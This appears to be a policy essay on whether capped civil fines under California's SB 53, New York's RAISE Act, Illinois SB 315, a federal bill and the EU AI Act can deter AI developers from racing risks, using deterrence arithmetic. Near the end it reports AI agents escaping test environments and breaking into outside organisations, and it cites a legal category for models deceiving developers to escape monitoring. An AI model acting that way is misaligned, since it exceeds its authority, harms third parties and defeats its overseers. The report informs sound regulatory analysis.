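# Whether bounded civil penalties can deter AI developers from risking an unrecoverable catastrophe

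## What a penalty must outweigh

A civil penalty is money that a public authority makes a company pay for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. Regulators use civil penalties against banks, polluters and firms that mishandle personal data. Legislators have recently begun to include them in laws on advanced artificial intelligence. California's law, for example, caps them at one million dollars. These penalties apply to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems and compete to release the next one first.

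Courts can deal with much of the harm an AI system might do after it happens, as when a customer loses money on a faulty product, sues, and is paid by the company. Penalties are harder to apply to an unrecoverable catastrophe, which would leave no developer to pay, no court to enforce payment and no claimant to compensate. Human extinction would be one example, and a collapse that destroyed the legal system would be another. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, calls such harms "practically non-compensable". He includes some survivable disasters, because they would bankrupt the company long before it had paid for the damage. As he understands the market, liability insurance tops out at around $10 billion. The host, Daniel Filan, says US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about a thousand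 deaths.

A penalty imposed only after an unrecoverable catastrophe is worthless as a threat. It has to apply earlier, to the conduct that creates the risk, such as skipping a required test. It also has to outweigh the private gain from racing, which is what a developer expects to earn by skipping or shortening a precaution to move sooner than its rivals. Some critics think no fine can outweigh that gain, and they want regulators to revoke licences, punish executives personally or ban the activity outright. Whether they are right depends in large part on arithmetic, most of which predates the AI industry.

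### The odds of paying

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who choose the way everyone else does. The essay is older than that reprint: Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, gives its original date as 1968. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as robbery and murder, so it carries over to companies easily enough. A person commits an offence, on this account, if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms and q the probability of conviction. The expected utility is then

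q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y),

where U turns money into satisfaction. For an offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes down to Y − q × f. The product q × f is the expected sanction: the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that an authority actually imposes and collects it. A $10 million fine that regulators manage to collect in one case out of ten weighs $1 million with such an offender.

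Someone who dislikes risk is deterred more by a larger punishment than by an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of someone who enjoys risk. Becker thought the evidence suggested that people who commit serious crimes enjoy risk. Large companies are usually modelled as risk-neutral, and the rest of the argument treats them that way.

In the risk-neutral case, Becker concluded that the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously, keeping the probability of being caught times the fine constant. Detection costs money, while a higher fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one party to another. This policy requires a punishment that can grow without limit, which a fine on a company cannot do.

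### The most that a fine can take

Civil penalties have two limits. The first is the statutory cap, the highest penalty the law allows for a violation, which lawmakers can raise whenever they have the votes. The second is the asset ceiling, which lawmakers cannot raise because the most anyone can collect from a company is what the company is worth.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how limited assets affect a party's behaviour. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 in liability the same as one that would bring $30,000. Shavell also considers an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant because it can lose no more than $100 million, and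 may then spend too little on safety.

Let x be the cost of care, r(x) the probability of an accident (which falls as care rises), H the harm and y the injurer's assets. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + r(x) × H. A risk-neutral, uninsured injurer that must pay for every accident instead minimises x + r(x) × y, because y is the most it can lose. If y is smaller than H, the injurer takes too little care. Care rises with assets, and an injurer with low enough assets takes none.

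Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, points out in his study of insurance for AI developers, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), that insolvency limits the liability of large firms too, although for a firm with considerable assets the limit matters only in a large catastrophe. He cites research on environmental damage as strong evidence that the effect is real. He also notes that limited assets can make precautions cheaper for a nearly insolvent firm, and in theory lead it to take too many, because some of the money it spends on them would otherwise have gone to its victims. But this subsidy matters less the rarer the accident, so it would do little to encourage precautions against a disaster with odds of one in a thousand.

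A company may also escape payment because nobody catches it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, observe that writers had used "judgment proof injurer" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing injurers who can't pay from those who escape. The distinction is useful for AI because the two problems need different remedies. More inspectors and better protection for whistleblowers make a sanction more likely, but they don't help when a company has too few assets to pay it.

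### Charging for the harm, or stopping the act

How large a penalty needs to be depends on what it is for. Becker wrote that if the state wanted only deterrence, it could bring the probability of conviction close to one and set the punishment above the offender's gain. If it wanted only to make the punishment fit the crime, it could set the punishment equal to the harm. He accepted neither as a complete policy because both ignore the cost of catching and punishing people, but they show the difference between pricing a risk and deterring an act. Pricing a risk means charging a developer the full expected harm to others, so that it weighs that harm as its own. Deterring an act means making it unprofitable, which requires a penalty larger than the gain, regardless of the size of the harm.

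Legal scholar Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984; summarized in "The Carrot and the Stick," *Regulation*, American Enterprise Institute, 1985) develops a theory from a closely related contrast. It argues that economists tend to see all law as a list of prices, that lawyers tend to see all of it as commands backed by threats, and that each group misses something. Cooter defines a price as money that officials charge for something they permit, and a sanction as a penalty for something they forbid. A price rises gradually with the amount of the activity, whereas the full sanction applies as soon as someone crosses the legal line. Because the typical sanction is more than adequate to deter most people, they respond strongly when officials move the line and only weakly to moderate changes in the penalty.

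When a fine is well below the gain from a violation, the developer pays it as a business expense and carries on. The conduct is still a violation under the statute, but in practice the fine is a price for committing it, and that price bears no relation to the harm.

The jump at the line also matters a great deal for companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might do. Cooter classed strict liability, under which a company pays for every accident it causes, as a price. He classed negligence, under which it pays only if its care fell short of the legal standard, as a sanction. Shavell proved that some injurers with assets smaller than the harm they might cause will take the efficient level of care under negligence but too little under strict liability. Injurers who meet the standard owe nothing under negligence, so taking care reduces their expected liability by more than it would under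 strict liability.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company 1% of its assets on average, so it is worth buying only for a company with more than $100 million. Under negligence, liability is all-or-nothing, so taking the precaution removes the whole 2% exposure and is worth buying even for a company with a little over $50 million.

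Deterrence depends on somebody drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct in the right place. Cooter advised using sanctions where officials know what good conduct looks like but cannot measure the harm in each case, and prices where they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is right. AI catastrophe fits neither case well, because nobody can measure the harm with any confidence and Weil doubts that officials know what good conduct looks like. He says that even the leading laboratories do not really know how to build safe systems, and he favours liability because it leaves the search for precautions to the companies, where most of the expertise is. Shavell similarly cautioned that safety regulation in general is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise it, and that a firm that obeys the rules does not bear the expected harm that remains.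 This is a drawback of deterring instead of pricing, since a fine can stop a developer from skipping a required test but does nothing about a danger that the test fails to detect.

### The condition for deterrence

These pieces combine into one inequality. A developer that cares about money and is neutral towards risk will forgo a forbidden shortcut if

q × S + p × A > G

where

- G is the private gain from racing;
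- q is the probability that a regulator sanctions the developer while the company still exists;
- S is the penalty, which is at most the lower of the statutory cap and the asset ceiling;
- p is the probability of catastrophe that the shortcut adds;
- A is the developer's own value, which it loses in the catastrophe.

The expected sanction is q × S. The term p × A belongs there because a disaster that leaves no courts leaves no developer either. Weil makes the point about the people in charge: whoever destroys the world dies too, which is bad for them, but they do not feel it as they would feel the loss of eight billion people and all future civilisation. So a developer's own ruin deters it, though far less than the full harm would. (Adding the two terms overstates the total by a hair, since a company that has paid a fine has less left to lose. With p this small the overlap is negligible.)

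In a hypothetical case, the gain G is $5 billion, the chance of a sanction q is 0.5, the added risk p is 0.1%, and the company's value A is $850 billion. The developer's own expected loss, p × A, is then $850 million. Under a statutory cap of $1 million, the expected sanction is $0.5 million. Together they come to $850.5 million, well below the $5 billion gain, so the developer goes ahead. The law provides only about 0.06% of the total deterrent, and the developer's own expected loss provides the rest.

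To deter the shortcut, the expected sanction has to cover the remaining $4.15 billion. If the chance of a sanction is 50 percent, the fine must be about $8.3 billion, which is 8,300 times the cap but just under one percent of the company's value.

To price the same risk, a penalty would have to equal the expected harm. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, a tenth of the regulators' figure that Filan gives, the harm is $8,000 trillion. A 0.1% chance of it is an expected harm of $8 trillion, over nine times the company's value. Even a regulator that was certain to take everything the company owned would collect little more than a tenth of that amount. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $80 trillion. Neither figure counts the people who would otherwise have been born later.

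A bounded fine can deter a developer from taking this risk even though it cannot match the expected harm. The $8.3 billion fine is roughly a thousandth of that harm, but it suffices because it only has to outweigh the $5 billion the developer stands to gain.

With these figures and no fine, self-interest leads the developer to stop only once p exceeds about 0.59%, or one in 170. But the expected harm to others exceeds the $5 billion gain once p passes one in 1.6 million. Only outside pressure will stop the developer from taking risks in the wide range between those two probabilities.

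If the gain rises to $500 billion and everything else stays the same, the fine has to exceed about $998 billion, which is more than the company is worth. Lifting the statutory cap no longer helps, because S can never exceed A. Fines and fear together can deter a gain of at most (q + p) × A, or about $426 billion here. The table shows how the fine needed changes with the odds of a sanction, keeping A at $850 billion and p at 0.1%.

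| Gain from racing | Chance of a sanction | Fine needed | Within the asset ceiling? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | 50% | $8.3 billion | yes |
| $5 billion | 10% | $41.5 billion | yes |
| $5 billion | 1% | $415 billion | yes |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | $1,038 billion | no |
| $500 billion | 50% | $998 billion | no |
| $500 billion | 90% | $555 billion | yes |

Becker's low-cost combination of rare detection and very large fines works in the upper rows of the table, but raising a fine above the company's value adds no deterrence. With $500 billion at stake, regulators need a better than 59% chance of detecting a violation, even if they are willing to take the whole company. Shavell's list of remedies for judgment-proof parties includes imprisonment, which may deter people who would not take care if only their assets were at stake, although he notes that it is costly for society to impose.

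### Winners, failing firms and optimists

The $998 billion result assumes that the company is still worth $850 billion when the penalty is due. A developer whose shortcut pays off will be worth more. If it has gained the $500 billion by then, the company has $1,350 billion to forfeit, and a regulator can collect the full $998 billion. With the asset ceiling at A + G, even odds of a sanction can deter gains of up to about $852 billion, twice the earlier limit.

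That is encouraging, but it depends on the gain being certain and remaining available to pay the fine. Suppose the $500 billion gain is instead an even chance of $1,000 billion or nothing. A developer that cuts the corner and gains nothing has only $850 billion, so in half of the cases it could not pay a flat fine of $998 billion in full. Shareholders may also have taken the profits out before the regulator acts. And a company that has just won a race of this size may have the lawyers and political allies to lower q just as the ceiling on S rises.

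A firm close to failure presents the opposite problem. If the developer is worth only $2 billion, the threats of a fine and of its own destruction together offset at most about $1 billion of a $5 billion gain, so no fine will deter it. Shavell's injurers with very low assets, who take no care at all, are in the same position. Trout counts financial distress among the forces that distort a firm's care, and he describes the AI industry as running an "existential race to capture market share". If that is accurate, even a rich developer can come to resemble a failing one. The value a developer expects to keep by behaving well restrains it, and managers who believe that second place means ruin do not expect to keep much. Rivalry also reduces the fear of shared ruin, an effect central to David Tan's model of such a race.

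The p in the condition is the probability that the developer's executives believe, because they make the decision, and they may put it far lower than regulators do. Trout finds reason to expect overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. Suppose regulators think that the shortcut adds a risk of one in a thousand and the executives think it adds one in a hundred thousand. By the executives' estimate, the developer's own expected loss is $8.5 million rather than $850 million, which removes nearly all the restraint that self-interest would have supplied.

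Disagreement over p hardly changes the fine needed for deterrence. In the example with the $5 billion gain, that fine rises from $8.3 billion to just under $10 billion, and even executives who put the risk at zero would be deterred by anything above $10 billion, which is G divided by q. A regulator can therefore leave the developer's fear out of the calculation with little loss of accuracy. It does need a decent estimate of G, which the developer knows better than anyone and has every reason to understate. A price depends much more on p. The same two estimates would put the charge at $8 trillion or at $80 billion, and the parties would have to settle which to use before anyone paid. Optimism weakens a fine more when it extends to q. Executives who are sure that their system is harmless may be just as sure that no regulator will ever prove a violation, and each time they halve their estimate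 of q, the fine needed to deter them doubles.

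## California's one-million-dollar cap and other fixed penalties in US law

The $1 million cap in the example of the developer with $5 billion to gain comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025. Its full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Some duties apply to all frontier developers, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones.

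A large frontier developer owes the penalty if it

- fails to publish or send a required document, such as its safety framework, its report on a new model, or its regular summary to the state of the risks from using its models internally;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith;
- fails to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of discovering it;
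- fails to comply with its own framework.

The civil penalty under California's act depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. California has no higher tier for repeat offenders, though accounts of the state AI laws often disagree about how they are treated. The penalty clause has the same wording in the codified version, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The act's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The maximum penalty per violation is one thousandth of that property threshold.

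The revenue test leaves an odd gap. A start-up could spend billions of its investors' money on a training run before it had much revenue. The act would still require it to publish a basic report on its model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause would not apply if it did neither.

### How many violations make a fine

SB 53 caps the penalty per violation but sets no ceiling on the total, so the Attorney General can sue over several violations at once and could in principle seek a multiple of the cap. But the act does not define a single violation or make each day of non-compliance a new one.

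Suppose that in one year a developer never publishes a framework, skips all four quarterly summaries and releases ten models without the required reports. If each omission counts once, the developer has committed 15 violations and faces at most $15 million in penalties. To reach $8.3 billion, the Attorney General would have to prove 8,300 violations and persuade a court that each deserved the maximum. A court might accept a way of counting that yields more violations, but it would have to find the justification outside the penalty clause.

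SB 53 describes its duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer that pays California's penalty can still be liable under another statute, or to someone it has injured. The provision does not affect how a court counts violations of SB 53.

### A rule that the developer writes

Most of the penalised failures concern paperwork or honesty. Only the duty to follow the framework governs how a developer handles a dangerous model, and the developer writes the framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies and its use of outside evaluators, but it does not have to reach any particular level of safety. In its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls this "a very light-touch approach"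 and notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

A developer breaks the law if it promises in its framework to run a test before release and then skips it. But it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a developer that wants to drop an expensive test can apparently delete the promise, release the model and publish the change and its justification by the deadline, without owing a penalty.

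This is the more serious criticism of SB 53, because raising the cap would not address it. A developer could find a substantial risk, report it accurately, describe some modest safeguards, release the model anyway and still comply with the law. The legislature declared that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to the risks, but it included this in the findings and did not make it a duty. Cooter's sanctions depend on officials deciding which conduct is forbidden, whereas under SB 53 the developer writes most of the standard it can be penalized for violating, and it can change that standard.

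### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and penalises the same four failures, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature originally passed the act with maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and some sources still give those figures, including Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)*, which reproduces the old penalty section. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that replaced that section, as MLex reported in *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* gives the current amounts. The old section also let the Attorney General seek injunctive relief, meaning a court order to do or stop doing something. The new section lists only monetary penalties,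 although the act preserves remedies under other laws.

The legislature cut California's cap by the same factor, from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cut among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the violation.

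New York separately bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of any fees it owes. A year without filing would cost $365,000 in penalties, which gives a company of this size little reason to file.

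Illinois adopted New York's amounts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again only the Attorney General can sue. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which notes that, unlike the other two states' laws, it requires an independent audit every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a summary of the auditor's findings. The framework and audit duties start in 2028.

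The audit requirement should raise the expected sanction by making it more likely that somebody notices a broken promise, but it does not increase the penalty itself. Even if detection became certain, the expected sanction for a repeat violation could not exceed $3 million. Skipping the audit is itself a violation, but a developer that skipped it every year from 2028 to 2032 would owe at most $13 million if each missed audit counted once. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, so neither company seems to have been alarmed by the possible penalties.

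A developer that breaks the same promise in all three states can owe all three penalties, because each statute leaves duties under other laws in place. The combined maximum is $3 million on the first occasion and $7 million on later ones.

### A fine tied to the cost of training

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would instead have set the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximums would have started at around $10 million and $30 million. New York's legislature later wrote the same amounts into the first version of the RAISE Act as fixed sums. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047's maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

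Tying the fine to training cost lets the regulator rely less on what the developer admits it stands to gain, because invoices record computing costs. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run presumably expects to earn more than that from the model, so the maximum fine rises roughly with the stakes. But a model's total value is a poor measure of what the developer gains by releasing it six weeks early with a test left out. The fines would also often have been too small. A first offence would have carried an $8.3 billion fine only if the training run had used $83 billion of computing, and a repeat offence only if it had used about $28 billion.

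According to the committee, SB 1047's penalties would have applied when a model had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or when it posed an imminent risk to public safety. Only the imminent-risk provision could have led to a fine before an unrecoverable catastrophe, after which no one would be left to collect it. But unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would also have required safety protocols before training and forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

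In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not object to the size of the penalties, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The narrower law that followed is fairly clear about its consequences, but $1 million is not a severe penalty for the companies it covers.

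### A million dollars a day

On the day SB 53 became law, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill with no upper limit on its fine. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, 2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and hand over materials on request, including code, training data and the model. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying. The fine for a violation would be "not less than $1,000,000 per day".

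At that minimum, a violation would have to last 8,300 days, almost 23 years, before the fine reached $8.3 billion. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and a fine at the minimum rate for all seven years would total just under $2.6 billion.

A race is usually over much sooner than that. If the shortcut gets a developer to market 90 days earlier and is worth $5 billion, it brings in about $56 million per day of violation, against a minimum fine of $1 million per day. To collect $8.3 billion over those 90 days, a court would have to impose about $92 million a day. The bill permits this because it sets no maximum, but its penalty clause gives no guidance on when to exceed the minimum or by how much. Executives respond to the penalty they expect to pay, so the lack of a maximum will do little to deter those who expect the minimum.

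The daily fine has one clear advantage over the state caps in that it gives a developer more reason to end a violation. Each further day costs at least another million dollars under S. 2938, whereas a developer that has already violated SB 53 may owe nothing more for letting the violation continue and so has little reason to stop because of the fine.

Like the state laws, however, S. 2938 would mostly punish developers for withholding information. They must submit to the tests, but the bill does not require them to pass. The programme would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found and send Congress recommendations for permanent rules, which could include licensing.

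A fixed penalty is also a smaller burden for a richer company. The table compares the penalties with the annual revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold and of a hypothetical company with $50 billion. The row for SB 1047 assumes a model whose training compute cost $1 billion.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
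| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| RAISE as first passed, repeat violation | $30 million | 6% | 0.06% |
| SB 1047, first offence | $100 million | 20% | 0.2% |
| S. 2938, one year at the minimum | $365 million | 73% | 0.73% |

The company at the threshold takes in $1 million every seventeen and a half hours, and the larger one every ten and a half minutes. Revenue doesn't measure what a company gains from a violation, but given the figures in the right-hand column, it is hard to believe that any of these amounts would change a decision about a major release. The S. 2938 minimum is the only penalty in the table that ranges from crippling for the smaller company to trivial for the larger one. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, as in the European Union, avoids that disparity.

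### The federal draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would change the standard developers have to meet. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have licensed private auditors check both whether a developer had followed the rules and whether its safeguards were good enough. Safeguards would be good enough if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 contain no such test. Auditors would find it very hard to apply because there is so little agreement about the probabilities, but it would at least let an outsider conclude that a candid and well-documented developer was running too great a risk.

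The draft also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53, counting any loss of control over a model. Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is hurt. SB 53 also counts harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The committee lists this narrower definition among the late amendments. The difference matters for near misses, the survivable accidents that show a much larger disaster could have happened, because a regulator can still act on them.

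One section of the draft is titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so Congress could override California's penalties.

### What a small fine can enforce

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that its penalties are meant to enforce disclosure, which is cheap, and not to deter catastrophic risk-taking, which is what the calculations above test. Suppose a company would save $200,000 in staff time by not writing a required report, but would face a 50% chance that the Attorney General would catch it and fine it $1 million. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the company would write the report.

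In a letter that the committee reproduces, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. A million dollars is a lot for a late form, but it is very little compared with what a developer could gain by hiding a finding that would have delayed a valuable release. Because the penalty depends on severity, a court can impose less for the late form but cannot go above the cap for the concealment. If hiding the finding protects $100 million in profit, the largest possible fine is 1% of that profit.

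Anthropic made a better case for the law in its letter of support. It argued that without SB 53, laboratories with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It added that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many rivals already followed. A small penalty can help preserve such practices, because each company gains little by abandoning them and mostly wants some assurance that the others won't. This gives little reason to expect that a small penalty would lead companies to take expensive precautions that nobody has yet adopted.

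Ordinary liability adds to the fines. Someone hurt by an AI system can still sue under existing law, and a company's failure to follow its own published framework might be useful evidence. When an accident doesn't bankrupt anyone, such claims could easily exceed the penalty, but they do not help with an unrecoverable catastrophe.

Reputational damage could deter more than the fine, because it begins as soon as a violation becomes public. In the example with $5 billion to gain, the added risk of the developer's own destruction already cost it $850 million on average. A 50% chance of losing another $8.3 billion, just under 1% of its value, added $4.15 billion to that average loss, bringing the total up to the gain. At those odds, an official lawsuit for lying about catastrophic risk would deter the shortcut if it reduced what investors would pay for the company by 1%, even with a negligible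 fine. A loss of that size seems plausible, although investors might also conclude that the company was winning.

A violation can damage a developer's reputation only if people find out about it. California exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from its public records law, and the state's yearly report on incidents will be anonymous and aggregated. Customers and investors may never learn that a developer failed to send a report or summary unless the Attorney General goes to court. If the developer removes a promise from its framework before acting against it, there is no violation for the Attorney General to sue over. Its reputation would then suffer only if people read the amended framework and understood what the company had removed.

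## Fines set as a share of turnover, from Facebook to the EU AI Act

A cap set as a percentage of turnover (a company's total sales) rises as the company grows, so lawmakers don't have to keep raising it. Turnover is also harder to reduce through accounting than profit, and a company that makes a loss still has turnover. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025, so a cap based on that year's profit would have been zero.

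The weakness of a turnover-based cap is that it depends on last year's sales, while a developer that skips a test to release a model sooner is after profits it expects over the coming years. Past sales and future profits are at least related in a mature business, but they have little to do with each other in an industry where sales can grow more than tenfold in a year.

### The maximum under Article 101

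The European Union's AI Act uses a cap of this kind for providers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules on models, withheld information or gave misleading answers, failed to take a measure the Commission requested, or refused to let the Commission examine a model.

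The €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, including the start-ups with almost no sales that California's penalty clause does not cover. Besides disclosure, the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, as Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The expected fine is lower than the maximum. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. In July 2026 the Commission announced a €890 million fine on Google under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of turnover for a first infringement. Google's parent company has annual revenue above $400 billion, so the fine was roughly 0.25% of turnover.

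Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows how large the maximum fine could be for one large developer. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. A fine imposed in 2026 could be at most $138 million, assuming that the "preceding" year is the one before the decision. A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on revenue for all of 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion. If the third and fourth quarters only matched that, 2026 revenue would be $39.4 billion and the maximum fine would be $1.18 billion.

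Even the smaller fine is 138 times California's cap for a single violation, but both fines are tiny next to the company's value. Some investors put that value at about $1.5 trillion in late October 2026, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). That one-week drop was more than 400 times the larger fine.

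A company worth $1.5 trillion might consider the hypothetical shortcut from earlier, which gains it $5 billion but adds a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The added risk gives the company an expected loss of $1.5 billion, so the expected sanction has to cover the remaining $3.5 billion. If the chance of a sanction is 50%, such a fine has to reach $7 billion to deter the company.

| Turnover | Maximum fine at 3% | Share of $1.5 trillion |
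| --- | --- | --- |
| $4.6 billion (2025) | $138 million | 0.009% |
| $39.4 billion (2026, if later quarters match the second) | $1.18 billion | 0.08% |
| $233 billion (needed for a $7 billion fine) | $7 billion | 0.47% |

With turnover of $39.4 billion, the cap would have to be about 18% to allow a $7 billion fine. Anthropic could pay that from the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June, so the fine is limited by the statutory cap rather than by the company's assets.

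The gap between the fine and the company's value exists because investors are paying for future profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A model that a developer uses only internally, to build the next one, brings in no sales. It could be the company's most valuable and most dangerous asset without adding to the turnover from which the Commission calculates the cap.

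A slow investigation can help the Commission if a company's sales are multiplying, because the maximum fine rises with them, in this case from $138 million to more than $1 billion in a single year. Delay is much less useful if the danger is a catastrophe that could happen before the investigation ends.

### What the Commission has done with the power

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

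The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. Some dealt with security, outside testing and monitoring. Others, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

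The harder cases came from two near misses that became public that summer. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays. In early November, the office asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

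By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within the month, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far. Four months is too short to call that a failure, because the procedure is slow by design. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can fine anyone. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, and court proceedings can extend that limit. A developer that expects to win or lose the race within two years may not worry much about a fine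 imposed in the fifth year.

Detection is a bigger problem. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which should help. But an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

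It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer that tests a dangerous model carelessly can be fined only after the model escapes, which may be too late. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better route, treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the courts accept that, the Commission could act on careless testing even when no model escapes.

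Political pressure may further lower the odds of a fine. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, after the Google decision, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with consequences. Soares also quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, as saying that the first three to six months are "likely to set the tone for years". If she is right, developers are forming their estimate of q now, mostly from requests for information.

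### Facebook's $5 billion

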